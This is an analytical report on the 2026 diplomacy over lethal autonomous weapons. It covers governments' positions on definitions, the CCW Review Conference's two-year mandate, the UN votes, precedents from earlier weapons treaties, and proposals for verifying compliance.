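| India | "with lethal force", and preferably "designed to" | The same weapons |
| Russia | "causing death to a person" | Attacks that destroy only objects |
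| China | "designed to be used to kill people" | Weapons built to destroy vehicles, radars or buildings |

The best reply came from Norway, which said that if the rules cover a weapon only when it causes a death, nobody can tell whether they apply until after it has been fired. Intent is no easier to establish, because most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that soldiers can use for different purposes. China's wording would probably exclude the drones that Russia sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even though one killed three people, because they were apparently targeting propane tanks.

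The CCW has had trouble with such wording before. Its protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, which lets armies treat white phosphorus shells as smoke munitions even though they cause severe burns. India acknowledged that this phrase had led to disputes but said "designed to" would be different without "primarily". Even without "primarily", a government could still describe its weapon's purpose as it liked.

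### India and China

India sounds more favourable to new rules than the other opponents. It told the expert group that the CCW should show it can build "normative regulatory frameworks" for new weapons, and that the definition should be neither too narrow nor too broad. But according to Military Times, it backs the American preference for guidelines over a treaty.

India is particularly worried about civilian technology. The draft definition refers to "technological components", which India observed have more peaceful uses than military ones, and it asked for a paragraph to protect civilian research and development. The concern may stem from India's nuclear history. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, other countries created the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports, and India spent decades largely cut off from nuclear trade. *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan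 Times, draws a different lesson from those events, arguing that India should help write the rules for autonomous weapons before they become entrenched.

China does not reject a ban in principle. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five features:

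- enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole of its task
- no way to stop it once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, circumstances or target
- an ability to learn by itself and expand its functions beyond what people expect

China presents these five features as describing a single category, so a weapon apparently needs all of them to qualify. The Harpy does not qualify, because it attacks only radars. A munition that searches for people does not qualify either if its operator can call it off. A weapon with all five features would already be illegal, because it would be indiscriminate. China considers even highly autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with humanitarian law.

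In 2018, campaigners counted China among 26 states that had endorsed a full ban (The Washington Times, 2018). This overstated China's position, since it had called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or making them.

China's statement last August shows that it still wants a narrow definition. It asked for the words about killing people, and it also wanted to delete a sentence saying that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has only programmed a set of potential targets. China feared that the sentence would cover ordinary missiles. Without that sentence, a government could claim that loading a target profile was enough human involvement to exempt a weapon from the rules. China's support for a ban will matter only if it accepts one that covers weapons armies might build.

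### Military reasons

Governments state some of their strategic reasons openly. In a January memo, the Pentagon set a goal of "Military AI Dominance", though the memo concerns military AI in general. American delegates also argue that fixed standards of human control would weaken their forces against adversaries who face no such limits, according to the Lieber Institute. An American national commission on AI gave similar advice in 2021, doubting that Russian and Chinese systems would undergo the same testing as American ones. Türkiye told the expert group that some weapons need limited autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when the enemy is jamming them.

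Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, warned against "quoting laws to men with swords" in a speech just before the Review Conference. WGCU cited the remark as a sign of growing American doubts about international law. If Rubio is right, the existing laws of war will not restrain such men either, which weakens his government's argument that those laws are enough.

Observers offer other strategic explanations. The Associated Press wrote in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV, that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. The military analyst David Sharp argues in The Insider's *США и РФ выступают против ограничений автономного оружия* (2026) that Russia, the United States and Israel all expect that they may have to fight, and so will not give up an advantage that an enemy outside the treaty could keep. He also doubts that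 China or Iran would comply if they signed. His explanation is plausible, and the American argument about adversaries supports part of it, but it is his own reading of these governments' motives.

The shortage of soldiers in the war in Ukraine may also be a motive for Russia, but this is an inference. Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons may help fill gaps at the front, work without a radio link and, if cheap, be easy to replace. Russia did not mention the shortage when it explained its position in August.

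That shortage alone cannot explain opposition to a treaty. Ukraine has the same shortage and its drones face the same jamming, but it called the expert group's draft a solid basis for agreement, while asking that any rules reflect the realities of war. Pakistan, despite having a much larger rival next door, also joined the states that wanted to use the draft for negotiations.

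## What did governments do after the appeal?

In the two months after Guterres's speech, a large majority of governments called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the CCW did not agree to start any. Its Review Conference in Geneva, where the United States, Russia and Israel could each block a decision, gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument. Governments left open whether that instrument will be legally binding.

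### The elements text

The largest step of the autumn came on 4 September, 18 days before the speech, when the expert group adopted its elements text by consensus, as its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. This completed the group's 2023 task from the CCW's members, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. Governments still had to turn the elements into finished rules.

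The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the next day that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). However, 128 is the number of parties to the convention, not a count of the text's supporters. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on the basis of its own reading of the text, which it put on record that evening. The Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the draft. They removed a requirement that a person verify military targets identified by AI before a strike.

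Even in its weakened form, the text gave supporters of a treaty a common draft to unite behind. When the expert group met in March, just over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end of that week, a group of African states had joined the call, bringing the total to more than 70, according to WILPF, the international women's peace organisation. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, just over half of the convention's total.

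### The October vote

On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The resolution calls on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument.

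The vote took place in the First Committee, although Excélsior attributed it to the General Assembly. The ICRC placed it in the committee in a statement of 21 November, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), as did the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun two days later in a detailed account of the conference documents. The full Assembly had apparently not yet voted when the Review Conference ended. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reported that the Assembly was expected to take up another of the committee's texts in early December.

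The two votes can differ by about a dozen, so it is easy to see a trend where there is none. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions where all three are known.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Asked Guterres to report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 for | 166 for, 3 against | Mentioned a two-tier approach as a possibility |
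| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked the CCW to complete the elements, with a view to future negotiation |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due after the Review Conference | Asked the CCW to negotiate an instrument |

The 2023 committee figures come from the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the Assembly's 2025 result comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The 2024 committee figure of 161 is inferred from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024), which notes that five states, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes in the full Assembly and brought the total to 166. Delegations probably miss votes for many reasons, so a gain of five is weak evidence of what governments think.

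Support in the 2026 committee vote was seven votes higher than the year before and one lower than in 2023. Support has stayed roughly flat even though the request has become much more demanding, going from a report by the Secretary-General to the start of negotiations.

The opposition's membership has changed more than its size. In the 2023 committee vote, Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against, Israel and North Korea abstained, and the United States voted in favor. By 2026, India, Mali and Niger no longer voted against, while the United States, Israel and North Korea did. Supporters kept their majority but lost the United States, which has the world's largest military budget.

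Support for a treaty in the CCW is also lower than the 163 votes suggest. The ICRC described the resolution as a call "to negotiate an instrument", which could be a political declaration, so a government that wants guidelines rather than a treaty could vote for it. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states do not belong to the forum they were asking to act.

### The proposals for Geneva

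Governments arrived at the Review Conference with incompatible plans for what should follow the elements text. In early October, the United States had suggested a five-year process for a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reported. Its working paper of 4 November set a target of the end of 2029 for a first version and called for a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the opposite proposal on 13 November. They wanted the expert group to negotiate a new protocol and deliver a draft within a year. They accepted that disagreements remained but said governments should settle them in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument.

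Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had also asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. Bonnie Docherty, who advises Human Rights Watch on arms, rejected the American timetable, pointing out that governments have agreed on treaties in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing the Guardian. Her comparison shows that a year or so is feasible when the negotiating states want a treaty, but it is less useful as a forecast for a body in which several do not.

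The table below is based on the documents that Nihon Jiji Shimbun compared. It includes another proposal from the conference papers and the decision that governments eventually adopted.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft to the CCW's 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
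| Further proposal | New protocol | Draft to the CCW's 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the CCW's 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

On Monday, before delegates had started on autonomous weapons, Russia blocked the conference's agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but under the consensus rule one objection was enough to block the agenda, and the session broke off. A Russian delegate also accused the European Union of making "politically motivated statements", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which drew on reporting by the German news agency DPA.

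The dispute seems to have had more to do with Ukraine than with autonomous weapons. Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union, an observer in the CCW, from denouncing the war. The dispute also took up conference time, which hurt the side that most needed a decision.

Delegates continued their talks informally. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published by HeadTopics, reported that on Thursday the Russian delegation kept asking for changes to the draft final report, including in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. It also reported that France was seeking support for a compromise combining binding and non-binding provisions. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these details carry less weight than the rest, but they are consistent with the record. The Greek site InfoCom also reported that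 some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure.

News reports disagreed about where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Guardian, as summarised in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, listed both among states that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. The French compromise may explain the disagreement, because a government that wanted only some provisions to be binding could be counted in either group.

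China's position was also unclear. It had abstained in October, yet according to Antena 3 it was among the states in Geneva that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, because it favours a binding instrument only once conditions are ripe. As long as other states are blocking the talks, China can express willingness on those terms without having to commit to a treaty.

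The conference was due to end on Friday evening. Earlier that day, the Egyptian delegation had shouted at the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, in protest because several countries that are not parties to the convention had been excluded from the negotiations. At the UN in New York, Egypt has supported action on autonomous weapons, telling the First Committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill.

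Negotiators then argued through the night, spending hours on a few words, including "negotiate". Thöni told reporters that some delegations would not accept that word in the mandate and that participants had settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV quoted the chosen word in English as "elaborate". Yeni Şafak relied on a French-language broadcaster, and the French verb *élaborer* can mean either. Delegates reached agreement some time after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

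Diplomats who took part told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and not acted in good faith, whereas the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The official record does not list the states that objected. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) blamed Russia, the United States and Israel for blocking a binding outcome. Both accounts are probably accurate. Any text without a commitment to a treaty met the United States' main demand, so its delegation could be constructive about the wording.

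### The two-year mandate

The final document tasks the expert group with developing an instrument by consensus, but leaves open what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and explain how to put them into practice. The conference also formally endorsed the elements text, so the group does not have to start again.

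Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year, with 2027 sessions from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the CCW's members in November 2027, and the group will submit its report to their 2028 meeting. The conference estimated the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700 and added one full-time post to the convention's small support staff.

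The report must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the CCW's members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must also consider whether humanitarian law needs codifying and developing. Supporters of new rules can use that question to argue for them, although most of the mandate is about applying existing law. Thöni said the talks would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, a distinction close to the two-tier approach.

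The new mandate requires the group to produce the instrument itself, while the old one required it only to agree on elements. The group will have only 20 days to do this, and the seven countries had wanted more than that for 2027 alone. Agreeing on the elements took six sessions over three years, and governments managed it partly by leaving out the prohibitions that divided them most.

The mandate does not require governments to negotiate a treaty, outlaw any weapon or stop using the ones they have. The group could recommend a declaration or guidelines, or fail to agree on any recommendation. Even if it recommends a protocol, the CCW's members would still have to adopt it in 2028, again by consensus. A government that opposes binding rules will have at least two more chances to block them, one in the group and one among the convention's members.

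News reports described the decision very differently. ABC Color wrote that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, although the word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The Associated Press described an agreement to extend discussions for two more years, which is closer but understates the decision, because the group now has to write something that governments could adopt.

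The conference left much of its ordinary business unfinished. It never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the preamble of its final declaration, and did not formally review how the convention and its protocols are working. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the missing review "very unfortunate" at a time of spreading wars, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The review would have covered landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms that are injuring civilians now.

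### How officials and campaigners judged it

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. She said the way to a binding treaty "is still open", and urged governments to start work on the Monday and aim for the strongest instrument they could get.

Thöni was more cheerful, telling reporters after the night's talks that the agreement was a major achievement for humanitarian disarmament and showed that diplomacy can still produce concrete results in a deeply divided world. As president of the conference, he had reason to defend the result, but he also had reason to want more, since Switzerland had co-sponsored the 2025 resolution looking ahead to negotiations.

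The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference did not agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and called the outcome a missed opportunity. It was somewhat encouraged by the overwhelming majority of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations. It also argued that the issue had become more urgent during 2026, as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

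Campaigners criticised the agreement more harshly. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", as quoted in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the agreement failed to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules as the technology advances. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

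Coyle's objection is the most precise of these, and it is largely correct, because the mandate leads only to a recommendation. Fihn's is a little unfair. The 2023 mandate did not ask governments for an instrument, whereas in 2028 they will either have one to consider or have publicly failed to produce one. One diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. That seems about right, given that Russia had kept the conference from adopting even an agenda.

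### How much the appeal achieved

Guterres's September speech probably changed very little. The expert group had already adopted the elements text, and by the end of March more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate. Six of the seven countries behind the Geneva proposal, all except Panama, had already sponsored the UN General Assembly's 2025 draft resolution, submitted almost a year before the speech.

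There is also little sign that Guterres persuaded any government. Committee votes for the resolution rose from 156 to 163, but that increase is within the range of earlier years, and the resolution's sponsors also lobby for votes. The five states that voted against it included the three whose consent mattered most in Geneva. The United States put forward its plan for a non-binding instrument about two weeks after he spoke. Russia blocked the agenda despite his video message on the opening day.

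The case is stronger for his appeals of July and October 2023. The UN's *Final report* (2025) records that in November 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group the mandate that led to the elements text. The mandate ran until 2026, the year he had named. He may have influenced that timetable, but diplomats often plan their work to finish in time for a Review Conference, and one was due that year anyway.

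His deadline may have mattered more as a standard for judging the result. Without it, two more years of drafting might have looked like ordinary progress for the CCW. Instead, even Nakamitsu, who defended the agreement, had to begin by explaining that the Secretary-General had asked for a finished treaty.

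## Could a treaty work without the main military powers?

Governments could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia or Israel. It would probably restrain the countries that joined, but it would do much less to protect people from those that stayed out. Earlier weapons bans have worked this way, and since 2025 five countries have left the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Compliance would also be harder to check than with landmines, because autonomy depends largely on software.

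### Two ways around the consensus rule

The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations and let the negotiators adopt a text by majority, as it did for nuclear weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), 123 states voted in 2016 to hold the conference that wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The conference met for about four weeks in 2017 and could decide substantive matters by a two-thirds vote. One state voted against the final text, and a single objection would have been enough to block it in the CCW.

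A group of willing states could instead hold its own conference outside the UN. The organisers would set the rules and could require governments to endorse the aim of a treaty before taking part. States negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties this way.

Human Rights Watch called for leaving the CCW in 2022 and was open to either route. Other campaigners preferred the Assembly. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a newsletter article on Guterres's 2024 report, noted that he had called the Assembly the most inclusive forum and had encouraged it to take up the issue alongside existing talks. The article urged the 27 governments behind the 2023 resolution to propose treaty negotiations there that October. The resolutions that followed left negotiations to the CCW.

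The October 2026 resolution received 163 votes, 40 more than the one that started the nuclear talks, so a majority for an Assembly conference may already exist. But some governments may have voted yes because the resolution kept the matter in the CCW. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found that most preferred the CCW. The officials generally thought a process outside the UN was unlikely or undesirable until states had tried every option within it. Many also didn't want to prejudge the expert group's work before its mandate ended in 2026. That mandate now runs to 2028, so they have the same reason to wait.

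Even Human Rights Watch and its partners asked for a CCW mandate in November 2026. After the Review Conference refused one, the ICRC told states to "find a way to deliver" on the 163 votes, according to A News, but did not name another forum.

The main objection to leaving the CCW is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons might not follow. Many of the officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed considered the support of such countries essential, and mentioned China, India, Russia and the United States. Some regretted that states had drafted the nuclear treaty so hastily. Others warned against giving a few military powers too much influence over the laws of war, especially powers with a poor record of obeying them.

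Human Rights Watch answers that a treaty can influence countries that reject it by making a weapon disreputable, and that strong rules are easier to agree on when opponents are absent. It also notes that by 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties and the CCW only 126. Those figures are good evidence against the claim that a treaty written outside the UN lacks legitimacy, but they don't resolve the objection about military powers, because China, Russia and the United States were among the 33 states that had not joined the landmine treaty.

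### What earlier treaties changed

| Treaty | How states adopted it | Position of the main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | By consensus in the CCW | The United States, Russia and China all joined |
| Landmines, 1997 | At a conference of willing states | All three stayed out |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | At a conference of willing states | All three stayed out |
| Arms trade, 2013 | By Assembly vote after consensus failed | China joined later, but the United States and Russia are not parties |

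#### Landmines

Parties to the CCW tightened its landmine rules in the mid-1990s but did not ban the weapons. In October 1996, 75 frustrated governments met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Only governments that signed a declaration committing them to that goal could negotiate the final text, although others could observe. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote, but the negotiators never needed one. The treaty opened for signature 14 months after Axworthy's challenge, and 121 states signed it at the signing conference.

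Human Rights Watch credits the Mine Ban Treaty with the destruction of more than 55 million anti-personnel mines and a significant fall in the annual number of new victims. The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which sought exceptions during the talks and never joined. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), American forces used such mines only once afterwards, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States produced no new ones and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

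That restraint was voluntary, so Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, could end it with a memo. On 2 December 2025 he rescinded the previous administration's restrictions and let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate after a time.

#### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in 2006 increased pressure for a ban, but the CCW's Review Conference that year did not agree to negotiate one. On the conference's last day, Norway announced that it would start talks outside the CCW. Forty-six states endorsed the goal in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin 15 months later.

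More than half of the countries with stockpiles of cluster munitions took part, as did two-thirds of those that had made or used the weapons. Britain's decision to support the draft helped win over other countries with stockpiles, according to Blanchard and Goussac. By 2022 the treaty's members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and Human Rights Watch knew of no reports that any member had used the weapons since the treaty's adoption. But Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

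The campaigns against mines and cluster bombs could both point to thousands of injured civilians. Some officials in Blanchard and Goussac's study thought rules on autonomous weapons would also need a clear, high-profile disaster. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia have not led to such rules so far. Governments can also count and destroy mines and cluster bombs, while a drone may become autonomous with a software update.

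#### The arms trade

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons and forbids governments from exporting weapons they know would be used for war crimes. The United States agreed in 2009 to negotiate it on condition that the talks proceed by consensus. A conference in July 2012 ended without agreement, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at another in March 2013. The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

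By November 2026 the Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties, including China, which had abstained in the 2013 vote to adopt it. Its effect on arms sales is disputed. Amnesty International, for instance, cited continued transfers to Israel during the war in Gaza as evidence that governments were not complying.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same procedure in 2028 if the expert group finishes a draft and a few states block it. But the three governments that blocked the arms trade text were fairly isolated, whereas the likely opponents this time include the United States and Russia. The draft would also contain concessions that negotiators had made to keep those opponents in the talks. Supporters would have to either reopen the negotiation to remove these concessions or adopt a weak treaty that its opponents still refused to join.

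#### Blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it widely. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists it among the successes of arms control. The main military powers accepted the protocol, which shows that consensus can produce a preventive ban.

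But they gave up relatively little. The protocol lets armies keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone. Autonomy is useful for many more military tasks than blinding lasers are. The protocol's phrase "specifically designed" also resembles the wording that Israel and China wanted for autonomous weapons. A ban that narrow might attract the main powers, but it would allow most of the weapons in dispute.

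### The landmine withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Finland announced similar plans in April. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, called withdrawal a logical and necessary step, according to Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*.

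A withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after a government notifies the UN. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and left in December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*. Poland gave notice on 20 August and left in February. Abramson calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Finland also planned to start mine training for conscripts in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*.

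Ukraine went further in July 2025 by declaring that it had suspended the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not allow withdrawal during an armed conflict. The other parties rejected the suspension that December, but they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply.

These exits suggest that a ban is weakest where its members feel threatened by a country outside it. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and all five departing states border Russia. They would have at least as much reason to stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty that Russia rejected. Blanchard and Goussac found that some governments were already unwilling to accept tighter limits than their current or future adversaries.

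A narrower ban might not be enough to keep threatened countries in a treaty. The ICRC would let armies keep autonomous weapons that attack tanks, which should make its proposal easier for those countries to accept. But the landmine treaty is similarly narrow, banning only anti-personnel mines. The five countries left it even though it allowed them to keep anti-vehicle mines, the type most useful against Russian tanks.

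Still, more than 160 states remained in the treaty, and they formally expressed regret that five had left. Human Rights Watch argues that those five have put civilians at risk unnecessarily. Their departure is strong evidence that a treaty without Russia would struggle along Russia's borders, but much weaker evidence that it would struggle among countries that face no comparable threat.

### Can anyone check compliance?

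Many arms treaties have no inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that they provided no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulated. The landmine and cluster munition treaties rely mainly on members' own reports.

Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might want more than that. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that arms limits always raise the fear that a cheating country will gain an advantage in war. The fear grows with the military value of the weapon.

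The outside of a drone reveals little about its autonomy, and in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects armies to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing wrong, technicians could load a different version of the software soon afterwards.

#### Inspecting code and chips

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a less intrusive inspection that covers only the parts of a drone that release its weapons. Inspectors would trace where those parts can receive commands from. If a firing command could come only from a human operator, the rest of the software could remain secret.

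Inspectors would keep a hash of the code they had examined so that they could detect later changes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The commonly used SHA-256 method reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters, and changing one letter would produce a completely different result. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code, so inspectors could store it without holding military secrets.

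A new hash would show that somebody had changed the code but not what they had changed. Armies at war update their software constantly, so inspectors would have to examine many innocent changes. The firing controls in existing weapons may also be too interconnected with other systems to separate, and Mittelsteadt expects armies would have to introduce suitable designs gradually.

Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips, but ordinary processors may be enough for a small drone. Radar-hunting munitions worked before such chips existed, and a drone with an AI chip may use it only to navigate.

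*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure chips that could provide assurances about how a drone makes decisions. If the chips only reported on the drone, its owner could stop the reports and break the rules at any time. Chips that enforced the rules would give a stronger guarantee, but it is still unclear how to translate treaty commitments into rules that a chip can check. Commanders might also refuse to depend on a chip that could disable their weapons in battle.

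*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests limits on computing power, which is easier to measure than autonomy. Its premise that more computing power means more military risk is still a hypothesis. The limits seem unlikely to work for drones like Russia's V2U, which runs on a small computer.

#### Records of each strike

Altmann would check what a weapon did in battle instead of what it might do. Under the scheme he developed with Mark Gubrud, armies would have to show afterwards that a person had controlled each attack:

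1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Computers calculate hashes of both recordings. The station immediately sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it as proof that the two were in contact.
3. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings.
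4. Months later, when the recordings are no longer useful to an enemy, the inspectors request some of them. They choose strikes at random or because something looked suspicious, and check that the recordings still match the hashes.

This would reveal whether an army had edited a recording. If inspectors learned from another source that a strike had taken place, it would also reveal whether the record of that strike was missing. The time stamps and video could show that an operator had approved a target in three seconds, which inspecting the drone could not show. Altmann suggests that inspectors investigate reactions that seem too fast for a person, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

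The hashes would not prove that a recording showed what really happened. An army could film someone pretending to choose a target that the software had already selected, or leave a strike out of the records. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

Altmann proposes that drones that explode on impact send their data to the control station just before the attack. Jamming would block these transmissions, so the records would be least complete in jammed areas, where autonomy is most useful.

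The scheme also assumes a treaty that requires human control of every attack by an uncrewed weapon, apart from close-in defence. Under the two-tier approach, some munitions could still find their own targets. The records for those munitions would have to include the target profile and the limits on area and time, and inspectors would check whether the strike stayed within them.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining the records with routine inspections of factories and bases and with governments' own intelligence. They think this would expose any violation large enough to threaten another country's security. That is plausible for a large programme, which needs tests, training and many people who could talk, but less so for a single unit that installs unauthorised software on a few dozen drones.

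#### Visible features

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, machine guns and the fittings that hold missiles. Altmann considers this the best option for verification but thinks it is too late for one, since about 40 countries already own armed drones.

Less ambitious rules could require governments to exchange photographs and measurements of their drones and let foreign observers attend exercises. These measures would help reveal new models and unexpectedly large stocks, but not whether a familiar model had become autonomous. A treaty could also require every armed drone to carry a radio antenna. Inspectors could easily spot a missing antenna, but the presence of one would not prove that anyone had used it to control a strike.

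#### Shared weapons reviews

Governments could share the reviews they carry out before adopting a weapon. Blanchard and Goussac suggest collecting best practices on how countries conduct these reviews and interpret the law. If governments also shared test results, others could spot careless testing and unusually loose interpretations of human control. They could not detect a secret weapon, invented results, a later update or use outside the conditions the reviewers approved. Countries could start sharing reviews without a treaty, even if they oppose one.

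#### Investigations after incidents

Investigators could examine wreckage, interview witnesses and search for video online. They might find a target profile that a treaty prohibited, but only if they could reach the site and, as in Zaporizhzhia, recover a computer with readable data.

They would also need somebody to start the investigation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another member at short notice, but none has ever done so, probably because it amounts to a public accusation. In another analysis of arms control, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) wrote that the depth of inspectors' access and agreed triggers for inspections are especially important when governments are likely to cheat. A treaty on autonomous weapons could, for example, require an inquiry whenever an uncrewed weapon killed civilians, so that no government had to make an accusation first.

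An investigation alone would not stop a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the Security Council. If a treaty on autonomous weapons followed that model, the United States and Russia could veto any penalty, even if neither had joined.
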